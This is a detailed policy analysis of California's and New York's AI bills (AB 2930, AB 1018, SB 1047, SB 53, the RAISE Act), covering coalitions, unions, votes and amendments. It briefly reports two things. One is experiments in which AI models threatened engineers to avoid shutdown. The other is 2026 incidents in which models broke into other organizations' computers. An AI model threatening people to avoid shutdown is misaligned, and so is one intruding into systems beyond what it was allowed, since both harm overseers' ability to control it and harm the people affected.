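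By July 2024 Bauer-Kahan had widened the bill to cover any tool that could change the outcome of a decision. Twelve of the 15 signers were then on record in support, all but SEIU California, Oakland Privacy and the California Nurses Association. The nurses' association still wanted the bill to exclude decisions about people already hired. The bill kept a 45-day right to cure violations and did not let individuals sue.

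ACLU California Action and the digital-rights group EFF opposed AB 2930 outright. The committee's analysis doesn't give their reasons, but their opposition suggests that civil-rights and civil-liberties groups are not a single bloc, even on discrimination. Both clearly cared about automated decisions, since in April 2025 they signed TechEquity's *CCPA Open Letter* (2025) with the privacy group EPIC and several unions, urging the state's privacy agency to finish its rules for decisions "impacting access and equity in our communities and our workplaces."

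### How the bills fared

AB 2930 passed the Assembly 50 to 14. On August 15, 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee limited it to employment, according to Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024). Two state agencies were already drafting rules for that field, so the amended bill would have added little, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it. KQED reported that nearly 100 companies had opposed the bill, including Pfizer, Blue Shield of California and the dating app company Bumble.

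AB 1018 began with more support. In July 2025 it had 57 organizations on record in favor, including Asian Americans Advancing Justice Southern California, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area and Fair Housing Advocates of Northern California. But it had 66 opponents, some with serious objections. Lenders pointed out that federal law already makes them explain a credit denial and let the applicant dispute the data behind it. They also said that mortgage companies had no practical way to handle appeals because they had not regularly reviewed applications by hand for almost three decades. Bauer-Kahan exempted many financial developers from the testing rules and made broader concessions to the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition.

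| | AB 1018 in early July 2025 | After amendments agreed that month | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests for disparate impact | Yes | Yes, at most once a year | No |
| Outside audits | Developers, and users whose decisions affect more than 6,000 people in three years | Developers only, from 2030 | No |
| Right to opt out | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
| Explanation after a decision | Within five days | Within five days | Generally only after an adverse outcome, with up to 30 days for some notices |
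| Correction and appeal | Yes | Yes | Generally only after an adverse outcome |

The concessions were not enough. On September 12, 2025, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until the next year to allow more talks with Newsom and its opponents, LAist reported. The potential cost was also in dispute. Legislative staff thought state and local agencies and the courts might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CalMatters (2025), although the state's technology department had reported that no state agency used high-risk automated systems. In the *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) from Bauer-Kahan's office, Samantha Gordon of TechEquity called the bill's protections "simple" and saw the "massive industry opposition" as a sign of how much they mattered.

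Bauer-Kahan revived AB 1018 in August 2026 without its testing and audit requirements, including the provision that would have revealed the 0.67 before anyone applied for a job. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), the Orange County Business Council acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill because it would add to businesses' compliance costs and legal risk. The bill was ready for a Senate vote on August 30, according to FastDemocracy, but it did not pass before the session ended and is now dead, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

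Supporters of these bills have struggled in other states too. Colorado's governor signed the first comprehensive state law of this kind in May 2024, requiring developers and users of automated decision systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. EPIC (2025) described AB 1018 as similar to it. Colorado's legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 and then replaced it that year. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it a month later. New York legislators have introduced a statewide bill, but the legislature's major AI law so far is the RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI.

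### Which groups took a position on the frontier bills

The support registers for the four California bills show little overlap between the campaigns. A dash in the table means only that the register does not list the group as supporting or opposing the bill.

| | AB 2930, July 2024 | AB 1018, July 2025 | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security California Action | Support | Support | Co-sponsor | Co-sponsor |
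| TechEquity | Support | Sponsor | – | Support |
| Oakland Privacy | – | Support | – | Support |
| Equal Rights Advocates | Support | Support | – | – |
| Greenlining Institute | Support | Support | – | – |
| Asian Americans Advancing Justice Southern California | – | Support | – | – |
| Lawyers' Committee, San Francisco Bay Area | – | Support | – | – |
| EPIC | – | Support | – | – |
| ACLU California Action | Oppose | – | – | – |
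| EFF | Oppose | – | – | – |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) lists no established civil-rights group in its early register. Some groups with related aims joined later, and by the time of the veto the sponsors could name the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation as supporters.

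SB 53 drew somewhat more interest. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists Rights4Girls, which campaigns against violence toward girls, among the bill's supporters. But only six of AB 1018's 57 supporters are also on that list under the same name: TechEquity Action, Oakland Privacy, Economic Security California Action, SEIU California, the California Federation of Labor Unions and Common Sense Media, a children's media group.

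None of the civil-rights groups in the table registered against either frontier bill, and none gave a reason in these records for staying out. Their absence does not imply opposition. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is on none of the four registers, including those for the discrimination bills, yet its president called for both kinds of law by signing Encode's 2024 platform.

TechEquity is the most useful case because Gordon commented on both causes. In September 2024, after the legislature had passed SB 1047 and Bauer-Kahan had withdrawn AB 2930, Gordon told CalMatters that California's AI rules still had "gaping holes" on discrimination and disclosure, but also called SB 1047's passage important progress. Gordon's complaint was about what legislators had left undone, so it is compatible with supporting a frontier bill.

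### Whether frontier bills divert attention

Alex Hanna, head of research at Distributed AI Research, a nonprofit created by former Google AI ethics researchers, was more critical. Hanna told CalMatters for the same article that SB 1047 showed lawmakers were paying too much attention to existential risk and too little to specific forms of discrimination. Hanna said the bill "got the most noise for God knows what reason" and would rather lawmakers consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it has already led to racial discrimination.

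People can make this criticism and still believe that catastrophic risk is real. Legislators, reporters and advocates have limited time, and a legislature that has just passed a famous AI bill may feel less pressure to pass another. Safety advocates reply that the two kinds of bill don't compete, and Encode calls the choice between them a false one. The bills mostly regulate different companies, and nothing in SB 53 stops the state from regulating hiring software. Gerard de Graaf, who headed the European Union's San Francisco office, also saw the bills as complementary, saying that AB 2930, SB 1047 and a bill on labeling AI-generated content would together do most of what the EU's AI Act does.

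Bauer-Kahan and Wiener supported each other's bills in committee. Bauer-Kahan voted to advance Wiener's SB 1047 in June 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024). Wiener voted for Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 the next summer, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025). Wiener formally asked to shelve AB 1018 on September 13, 2025, the day SB 53 won final passage, but Bauer-Kahan had announced the delay the day before, and Assembly members need a senator to handle their bills on the Senate floor.

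There is also little sign that the frontier bills took legislative time away from the discrimination bills. SB 1047 and SB 53 started in the Senate and the discrimination bills in the Assembly, so they were in opposite houses for most of each session. Committee staff did have to analyze both kinds. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analyses of SB 1047, AB 2930 and AB 1018 all carry the same staff member's initials and run to 38, 22 and 24 pages, respectively. SB 1047 got the most attention, but the other two also got substantial analyses.

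Lobbying reports don't show how advocates or unions divided their time and money between the causes. Economic Security California Action supported all four bills. Encode is the critics' best example, since it began by working on bail algorithms and now works mostly on other things. The safety groups also did little to show that the causes help each other. Encode, the Secure AI Project and the Future of Life Institute all backed SB 53, but none was on AB 1018's register that July.

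Opposition explains the discrimination bills' failure better than the diversion of effort to frontier bills does. In September 2025, nine organizations were on record as opposing SB 53 or seeking amendments to it, compared with 66 for AB 1018 that July. The additional opponents were largely hospitals, insurers, lenders and other organizations that use automated decision systems. The University of California supported SB 53, which could bring it a public computing cluster, and opposed AB 1018, which would have regulated its own decisions. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) partly credited technology companies with stopping AB 1018. These opponents would have had the same reasons to fight AB 1018 without a frontier bill.

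Competition for Newsom's approval is harder to rule out. AB 1018 stalled in 2025 partly because Bauer-Kahan needed more time to negotiate with him, and he signed SB 53 two weeks later. A governor who wants to look both responsible and friendly to business may prefer to sign the AI bill with fewer opponents. The contrast was sharper in 2026, when the legislature let AB 1018 die but passed the two AI monitoring bills that Newsom signed. Bauer-Kahan was also behind those bills, along with Sen. Jerry McNerney, according to McNerney's office.

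## How Democratic and progressive lawmakers divided

Democrats in Congress also complained that SB 1047 put remote dangers ahead of present ones. On August 7, 2024, after the state Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1, Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked the state legislature to set it aside. In her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move so quickly.

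Eight days later, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "more harmful than helpful" in her own statement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). These nine were a minority of California's 40 House Democrats and came from different wings of the party. Khanna, a prominent progressive, had co-chaired Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, while Peters, Bera and Correa belonged to the centrist New Democrat Coalition.

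### The case against SB 1047

Lofgren's main objection was that the science wasn't ready, because there were no agreed tests that could establish with confidence whether a model was capable of "critical harm". She saw little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that the August 15 letter made the same complaint about "hypothetical existential risks". Khanna said he had long pushed for AI rules that would protect workers and address deepfakes and growing inequality, but worried that this bill would be ineffective, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

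The opponents also thought Congress should be the one to regulate AI safety. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) reminded the speaker of the state Assembly that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air rules against federal preemption. They argued that AI safety was different because it affected the whole country and would require international agreements. They also doubted that a state law could work. If California discouraged a company from publishing a dangerous model, someone in another state could publish one like it, and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons of mass destruction.

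Their most specific objection concerned open models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, study and change the model. Small companies and university researchers depend on such models. Lofgren warned that developers would stop publishing models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. She also predicted that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer could "pull the plug at any time."

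Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, raised similar concerns in a joint letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which develop and share open models. The three organizations supported the bill's goals but wanted changes to protect open-source work.

Lofgren and Eshoo also disagreed with Economic Security California Action about how the bill would affect corporate power. They feared it would entrench the largest companies by cutting off smaller competitors' supply of free models. They added that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could come to dominate the regulator.

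### Wiener's answer

In a statement from his office on the day SB 1047 passed the Assembly, Senator Scott Wiener presented it as a modest bill that turned promises the largest companies had already made into law. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig also presented it as modest in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They called it the "bare minimum" and pointed out that companies would not need a license or a government agency's permission to train a model.

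Wiener had the stronger argument about federal action. Government Technology quoted him as saying that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks". Lofgren and Eshoo could point to a 2020 law on AI research, 15 hearings that dealt with AI's risks and voluntary federal guidance, but none of these required a developer to do anything before releasing a dangerous model.

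Encode Justice's *Setting the Record Straight* answered the complaint about immature science by noting that leading laboratories had already promised the White House they would test their models and reduce risks before release. It also said the House members were wrong to claim that the bill made developers follow federal testing guidance that didn't exist. The bill did not make the guidance binding, and the federal standards agency, NIST, had published some that July. This corrected the letter's error, but the opponents were still right that the tests were crude.

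SB 1047 also did not keep California from acting on present harms. In his message vetoing the bill, Newsom praised several others from the same session on deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and workforce disruption.

Wiener took the objection about open models more seriously and changed the bill in response. He amended it ten times. According to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), the changes limited the shutdown duty to models still in the developer's possession and ended the developer's responsibility for an open model once someone had altered it so much that it was effectively a different model. He also dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

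The final text set the threshold between an altered model and a new one at $10 million of additional training. Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model and publishes the weights, and someone else spends $20,000 removing its safeguards. The altered version would still count as derived from the company's model. Before publishing, the company would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such versions from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the company hadn't done so and someone used an altered version to cause such harm, the company could have faced a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation, plus damages.

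The amendments addressed the concern about shutdowns but not the one about liability. Nobody knows how to reliably stop people from removing a model's safeguards once its weights are published, so a cautious company might have kept its strongest models closed. Whether that would have been bad depends on how dangerous the models were. Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that advised against restricting open models for the time being but also recommended that the government keep watching for new risks.

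### How the legislature voted

Opposition grew as the bill advanced. No one voted against it in its first Assembly committee in June 2024, but one member did in July and three did in mid-August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). On the Assembly floor, 16 members voted against it.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
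| First Senate vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Assembly members not voting | 15 | 14 |
| Assembly Democrats voting yes | 46 of 62 | 55 of 60 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

Wiener's office announced the Assembly vote on SB 1047 as 49 to 15, but the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists it as 48 to 16. Assembly members can add or change votes after a roll call if the result stays the same, so early tallies are often slightly wrong.

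Seven Democrats voted against SB 1047: Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Seven more were present but did not vote: Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua. Two more, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were out sick. Two Republicans voted for the bill.

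A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting no, without putting the member on record against a colleague. Not voting can be deliberate, as when two Democrats changed their votes on a tenancy bill that same day from "aye" to "not voting". But members also miss votes for ordinary reasons. A Senate floor analysis of SB 53 records no vote from Cervantes, by then a senator, when the bill first reached the Senate floor, although she had voted for it in committee.

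Membership in the party's left wing doesn't predict the vote well. Alex Lee, who has chaired the legislature's progressive caucus, voted for SB 1047, as did most other Assembly Democrats. A vote the same day on AB 1840, which would have opened a state home-loan program to undocumented immigrants, provides a rough measure of ideology. About nine in ten of the Democrats who voted for SB 1047 supported AB 1840, as did 11 of the 14 who opposed SB 1047 or didn't vote on it. SB 1047's supporters may have been a little further left on average, but the difference is about two votes. In Congress, Khanna signed the same letter as the centrists.

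Union ties predict even less about how Democrats divided. Nearly every Democrat in the legislature runs with some union support, but few unions had publicly supported SB 1047 by June, so they gave lawmakers little reason to treat it as a test of loyalty.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, was one of the three leaders of the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing the bill. According to the office of Senator Scott Wiener, Newsom wanted an "empirical, science-based" study of the models' capabilities and risks. Lofgren had asked for something similar. When Wiener presented SB 53 to an Assembly committee in 2025, he began with the veto and the experts' work, according to a CalMatters transcript.

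The experts told lawmakers to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. SB 53 follows this advice by excluding harm from information a model provides if people could find it elsewhere in much the same form. The experts also compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. They argued that government can't gather good evidence about a product if only its maker has the data. Lofgren had seen the lack of evidence as a reason to wait, but the experts thought it justified requiring disclosure.

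SB 53 therefore kept the disclosure rules and dropped most of the liability. The state could fine the company in the earlier example for breaking those rules, but SB 53 does not make the company pay damages when a stranger misuses its model. The company can also publish the model's weights without promising that nobody will remove the safeguards.

Most of SB 53 consists of three things the House opponents had said they could accept. In their August 2024 letter, Lofgren and Eshoo supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections and called the public reporting requirements a "positive change." Soon after the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that advocates for AI safeguards, pressed Pelosi and other House opponents to pass the parts they liked at the federal level (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*), but California acted first.

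Eight of the 14 Democrats who had voted against SB 1047 or not voted on it were still in the Assembly in September 2025, and six of them voted for SB 53, according to FastDemocracy's list of the 59 ayes. Of the six, Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Valencia had voted against SB 1047, and Boerner, Nguyen and Quirk-Silva had not voted. The other two, Bains and Jackson, are not on the list, and neither are Jesse Gabriel, Tina McKinnor and James Ramos, Democrats who had supported SB 1047. SB 53 did no better than SB 1047 in the final Senate vote.

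The House Democrats seem to have stayed out of the fight over SB 53. The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doesn't include any of them in its arguments or its list of opponents. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face aren't on the list either. Anthropic, which had suggested amendments to SB 1047, supported SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

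Business groups objected again, though more mildly. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still wanted the bill to say that a developer isn't responsible for models that unrelated parties have substantially modified. They also complained that SB 53 left out small developers that could build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lofgren and Eshoo had worried about the burden on small firms, so amending the bill to cover small developers might have revived part of the original opposition.

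### The same lawmakers on preemption

Democrats who opposed SB 1047 did not necessarily support federal preemption. Of the nine House Democrats who had opposed the bill, Eshoo and Cárdenas retired in January 2025. The other seven, including Khanna, Lofgren and Pelosi, all voted that May against the budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium. So did Luz Rivas, who had voted against SB 1047 in the Assembly and then won Cárdenas's seat.

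That vote is weak evidence of their views on AI, because every House Democrat voted against the bill, which also cut Medicaid and taxes. But a lawmaker could reasonably hold both positions, thinking that California should wait for a federal law and that Congress shouldn't stop California without offering one. Lofgren and Eshoo had asked the state to defer to "federal legislative efforts", and the moratorium came with no federal rules to defer to.

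Two days before the House vote, more than 30 California legislators from both parties urged House leaders and the state's congressional delegation to drop the moratorium, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). Nine months earlier, some members of that delegation had told the legislators that AI safety should be left to the federal government.

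Lofgren's 2024 case against SB 1047 has held up only in part. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", but the next year the House voted to stop states from regulating AI. Her description of the risks as hypothetical has also become harder to defend since models began breaking into other organizations' computers in 2026. Those incidents are evidence that developers can lose control of their models, though not that the models can cause mass casualties. Newsom, who had shared some of her doubts, responded to the incidents by reviving parts of SB 1047.

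### Money, districts or conviction

Some of the House opponents were Democrats from technology districts who may have been protecting their local industry. Lofgren, Khanna and Eshoo represented Silicon Valley, and Pelosi represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Their letters also emphasized the risk that companies would leave California or refuse to release models there. This explanation fits less well for the other five signers, who came from Sacramento, San Diego, Orange County and the Los Angeles area.

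Assembly members' districts do little to explain their votes. Among the Democrats who voted no, only Low represented Silicon Valley. The others came from Bakersfield, Thousand Oaks, Sacramento, Irvine, the San Fernando Valley and Anaheim. Marc Berman, whose district includes Mountain View, where Google is based, voted for the bill. So did Lee and Ash Kalra, who represent other parts of Silicon Valley, and both of San Francisco's Assembly members.

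Committee work better explains the House letter. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the science committee, and Eshoo, Peters, Cárdenas and Barragán sat on Energy and Commerce, which handles much of the House's technology legislation. Members who expect to write national rules have reason to object when a state legislates first, whatever their district or ideology. This would also explain why Khanna, a progressive, didn't take the same position as Economic Security California Action.

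Some suspected Pelosi of a more personal motive for opposing the bill. Politico had reported that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for the House seat Pelosi held. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections" and described the bill as "well-intentioned as it is ill-informed." Wiener entered the race in October 2025, and Pelosi announced her retirement the next month. The rivalry was real, but eight colleagues with no stake in the seat had also opposed the bill.

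The influence of donations is the hardest to test. Technology executives and employees are constituents in much of the Bay Area and give to politicians on both sides of this issue. A company may also donate to a lawmaker because it already likes how she votes. Only seven Assembly Democrats voted no, so comparing their donors with everyone else's could easily show a pattern by chance.

The move to SB 53 also doesn't show whether lawmakers were acting on conviction or following their donors. The bill dropped liability and mainly asked companies to disclose what they were doing, so lawmakers who sincerely objected to liability and untested science had good reason to vote for it. But those changes also made the bill cheaper for industry, so lawmakers who were following their donors had reason to switch too. The best evidence for conviction is that, a year before SB 53 passed, Lofgren and Eshoo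 wrote down which parts of the earlier bill they supported, when they could have simply opposed all of it.

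## Who backed the RAISE Act in New York

New York's lawmakers were less divided over frontier AI than California's, and the RAISE Act passed both houses on June 12, 2025, with wide support from both parties. Unions did not campaign much for the bill, although New York is one of the most heavily unionized states and a labor campaign would have been influential. The Public Employees Federation (PEF) publicly argued for RAISE, while most other unions were working on different AI bills. Many of those other unions supported Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, when he ran for Congress in 2026.

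The record of who supported RAISE is less complete than California's because New York's legislative committees don't publish lists of a bill's supporters. Groups instead state their positions in memoranda, letters and press statements, so a union could have lobbied for RAISE without leaving a public record.

### A union president on catastrophic risk

PEF represents the state government's professional, scientific and technical employees. In November 2025, a month before Hochul's decision, its president, Wayne Spence, wrote a newspaper column with Bores, *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025). They started from the idea that any public employee's basic job is to keep the public safe, and warned that leading companies had released models that could help someone develop a dangerous virus. They compared the bill to building codes and to inspections for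 asbestos and lead. Unlike SAG-AFTRA's letter on SB 1047, which had begun with deepfakes and stolen likenesses, the column went straight to catastrophic harm. It did not mention layoffs or workplace surveillance.

They also wrote that AI systems in experiments "often threaten engineers and lab employees to avoid being shut down." Researchers designed such experiments to pressure models with the threat of shutdown, so the results are better evidence of what models might do than of how they usually behave.

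After Hochul signed the bill, Walker (2026), writing for PEF's members, credited the union with securing "the first real regulations" on generative AI development. California had passed SB 53 three months earlier, and PEF was one of several supporters of RAISE. But Walker does confirm that the union had formally endorsed the bill.

The position of the New York State AFL-CIO, the state's main labor federation, is less clear. The federation posted the column on its website and included RAISE in its *2025 End of Session Report*, between a bill on government use of AI and one on digital performers. But it seems to have published no memorandum of support for RAISE. In the week RAISE passed, the federation's *Legislative Alert* (2025) featured a bill to let the state labor board step in when the federal one fails to act. One alert is weak evidence of the federation's priorities, but its other work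 on AI also focused on other issues.

### What New York labor wanted from AI laws

New York unions mostly wanted rules on how employers use AI. They had already won the LOADinG Act of 2024, which makes state agencies disclose their use of automated decision systems and protects state workers from displacement by AI. When Hochul signed it, New York State AFL-CIO president Mario Cilento said the union movement had "prioritized ensuring the responsible use of artificial intelligence by all employers".

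| Bill | What it does | Labor's public role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOADinG Act | Disclosure of AI use by state agencies; job protections for state workers | A priority for the AFL-CIO and PEF | Law since December 2024 |
| Government AI bill (S7599) | Extends those protections to public universities, local governments and schools | CSEA led the campaign; PEF and the AFL-CIO backed it | Law since December 2025 |
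| Two performer bills | Heirs' consent for digital replicas of the dead; labels for synthetic performers in advertisements | SAG-AFTRA championed both | Signed December 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Safety duties for frontier developers | PEF endorsed it; the AFL-CIO listed it in its year-end report | Signed December 2025 |
| Employer reporting bill (S8706) | Yearly public reports on how AI affects jobs, from employers with 50 or more workers | The AFL-CIO published its support | Before the legislature in May 2026 |
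| FAIR News Act | Rules for AI in newsrooms | Several unions published memoranda of support | Before the legislature in May 2026 |

The 2025 government AI bill was the most valuable to union members. CSEA (2025), a large union of state and local government workers, said it had "led the charge" for the bill so that new technologies would not replace its members. That law gives a school secretary some protection if her district buys software that can do her job. RAISE does not make her job safer, though it may require the company that built the underlying model to tell the state about a dangerous incident.

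Performers had been working on their bills for longer. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Protecting NY Entertainers Gain Key Labor Support* (2024) reported that the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters were already lobbying in May 2024 for disclosure of AI in advertisements and workers' consent before anyone used their likenesses. Hochul signed two performer bills at SAG-AFTRA's New York office in December 2025, according to NYC CLC's *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA New York Office*. Newsom had held a similar ceremony in Los Angeles in 2024 before vetoing SB 1047.

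In 2026 the AFL-CIO turned its attention to AI-related layoffs. Its *Legislative Alert* (2026) describes an employer reporting bill that would make companies disclose whether AI had contributed to layoffs, alongside the advance notices that state law already requires for large ones. The clearest contrast with RAISE is the NY FAIR News Act, a bill limited to one industry. Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) contains memoranda from the AFL-CIO, SAG-AFTRA, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and several other unions, and no comparable set is known for RAISE.

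### Civil-rights groups, parents and progressives

New York legislators tried to campaign for the different kinds of AI bill together. On May 20, 2025, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chaired the technology committee, held a press conference for a package that included RAISE, a broad discrimination bill called the New York AI Act, the government AI bill and a requirement that businesses assess AI's effects on their workers. The New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (2025) lists the AFL-CIO, PEF, EPIC and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy and civil-rights group, among the participants.

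Their presence is weak evidence that they supported RAISE. Cilento and PEF's representative spoke about the government AI bill. EPIC praised Gonzalez for protecting people from discrimination "and other harms", and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project attacked the proposed federal moratorium, which Gonzalez also opposed at the event. The Project may have done more for RAISE later, since *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post by a supporter of the bill, mentions an event the group held.

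Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025) described RAISE as one of three bills that civil-rights advocates supported. Civil-rights groups had more obvious reasons to care about the other two, which dealt with health data and addictive social media, so the article doesn't show who backed RAISE in particular.

The best-documented public pressure came from parents. More than 150 of them wrote to Hochul on December 12, including some who had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, published the letter and organized it with ParentsTogether. By its own account, the group had also signed a coalition letter in November arguing that RAISE could prevent a repeat of the mistakes lawmakers made with social media. Two students asked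 in the Buffalo News why AI companies should face fewer rules than the students did at school.

These appeals drew on experience with earlier products more than on the bill's contents. RAISE covers catastrophes such as biological weapons, and would do little about a chatbot that harms one child. Similarly, the arts organization Dance/NYC supported the bill in *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) as groundwork for later laws against the theft and replacement of dancers' work. It also told readers that RAISE would require outside audits and protect whistleblowers, but legislators had removed both provisions before passing the bill.

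### From passage to Hochul's rewrite

Industry groups began fighting the bill before it passed. In a May 2025 letter published by the R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, a group of associations called its burdens on developers "unworkable". The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers and academics, warned in June that the bill would undermine New York's position as a center of AI innovation.

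NetChoice (2025), a trade group for large internet companies, asked Hochul for a veto five days after passage. It objected to another state adding its own rules and argued that RAISE blamed developers for what criminals did with their products, whereas carmakers are not held liable for speeding drivers. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, had also used a comparison with cars, asking in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) whether parents would let a child ride in one without seatbelts or airbags. His comparison fits the June text better, because a ban on unreasonably risky releases is closer to a rule against selling defective cars than to a fine for someone else's speeding.

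Lobbying resumed in the fall, when NetChoice and the American Innovators Network pressed Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). In November the political committee Leading the Future made Bores its first named target. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman personally backed the committee, according to the Tech Oversight Project.

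New York's governor has unusual control over when she acts on a bill, because the legislature by custom holds it until she asks for it. RAISE reached Hochul on December 9, which gave her until about December 20 to act. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* gives estimates ranging from one in seven to one in three for how often she demanded changes before signing a bill. Supporters of AI regulation outside the unions also had something to offer her. The same post describes an AI-themed fundraiser that Bores held for her in October, which raised $250,000.

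Hochul's opening proposal replaced the bill with nearly the exact text of SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the sponsors could not accept it and the talks stalled for a time. Legislators then won back the 72-hour reporting deadline and secured the new oversight office. Companies would also have to report an incident when they reasonably believed one had occurred. Their safety plans would have to describe in "detail" how they *handle* risks, while Hochul's version had required them to describe only how they *approach* them.

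The sponsors lost their ban on releasing unsafe models and their test based only on computing costs. Without that test, a company such as Safe Superintelligence could train a frontier model without planning to earn revenue soon. Under the agreed text, it would avoid most of the duties until its revenue grew.

Hochul signed the bill about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". But Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, also welcomed the result because it brought New York's law close to California's. A few days earlier, parents and students were urging Hochul to sign the original text and not "Water It Down", in the words of the headline of the Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push for Gov. Hochul* (2025).

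Neither Route Fifty's account of the bargaining nor the New York State Senate's announcement of the deal mentions a union, civil-rights group or progressive organization taking part. They may have lobbied in private, but the outcome also suggests that labor had little influence on the text. The final law has no whistleblower protections, which were the most obvious thing for a union to request. California's SB 53 has them, and an early draft of RAISE did too, with penalties of $10,000 per employee for retaliation. The omission matters less than it would in California, because New York's general whistleblower law already protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

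As agreed, legislators passed the replacement text, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. The AFL-CIO's year-end report still describes the stricter June version and gives its effective date as March 19, which would have put that version in force for eight days before the replacement was signed. Lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal (2025) said the final law's penalties carried "modest" stakes and noted that the new office would have less power than the sponsors had hoped.

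### Bores's run for Congress

Labor was much more visible in Bores's campaign for the Manhattan House seat Jerry Nadler was giving up. City & State (2026) reported that District Council 37, the city's largest public-sector union, endorsed him in March 2026. The city and state teachers' unions and the union for City University faculty and staff did too. CWA District 1 listed him among its endorsed candidates. The New York State AFL-CIO (2026) called him "the union movement's clear choice" and praised his legislation on AI's negative effects.

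AI was only one of their reasons. UAW Region 9A's *NYC CAP Announces Fourth Round of 2026 Endorsements* mentions AI regulation along with Medicare for All and Bores's visits to its picket lines. City & State's *UFT backs Alex Bores in NY-12* (2026) pointed out that the city's teachers had a reason to oppose his main rival, Assemblymember Micah Lasher, who had once worked for the charter school movement. Our Revolution, the progressive group that grew out of Bernie Sanders's 2016 campaign, tied its support more closely to the bill. Its *Alex Bores for Congress in NY-12* praises him for passing RAISE and presents the technology billionaires' spending as the best argument for electing him.

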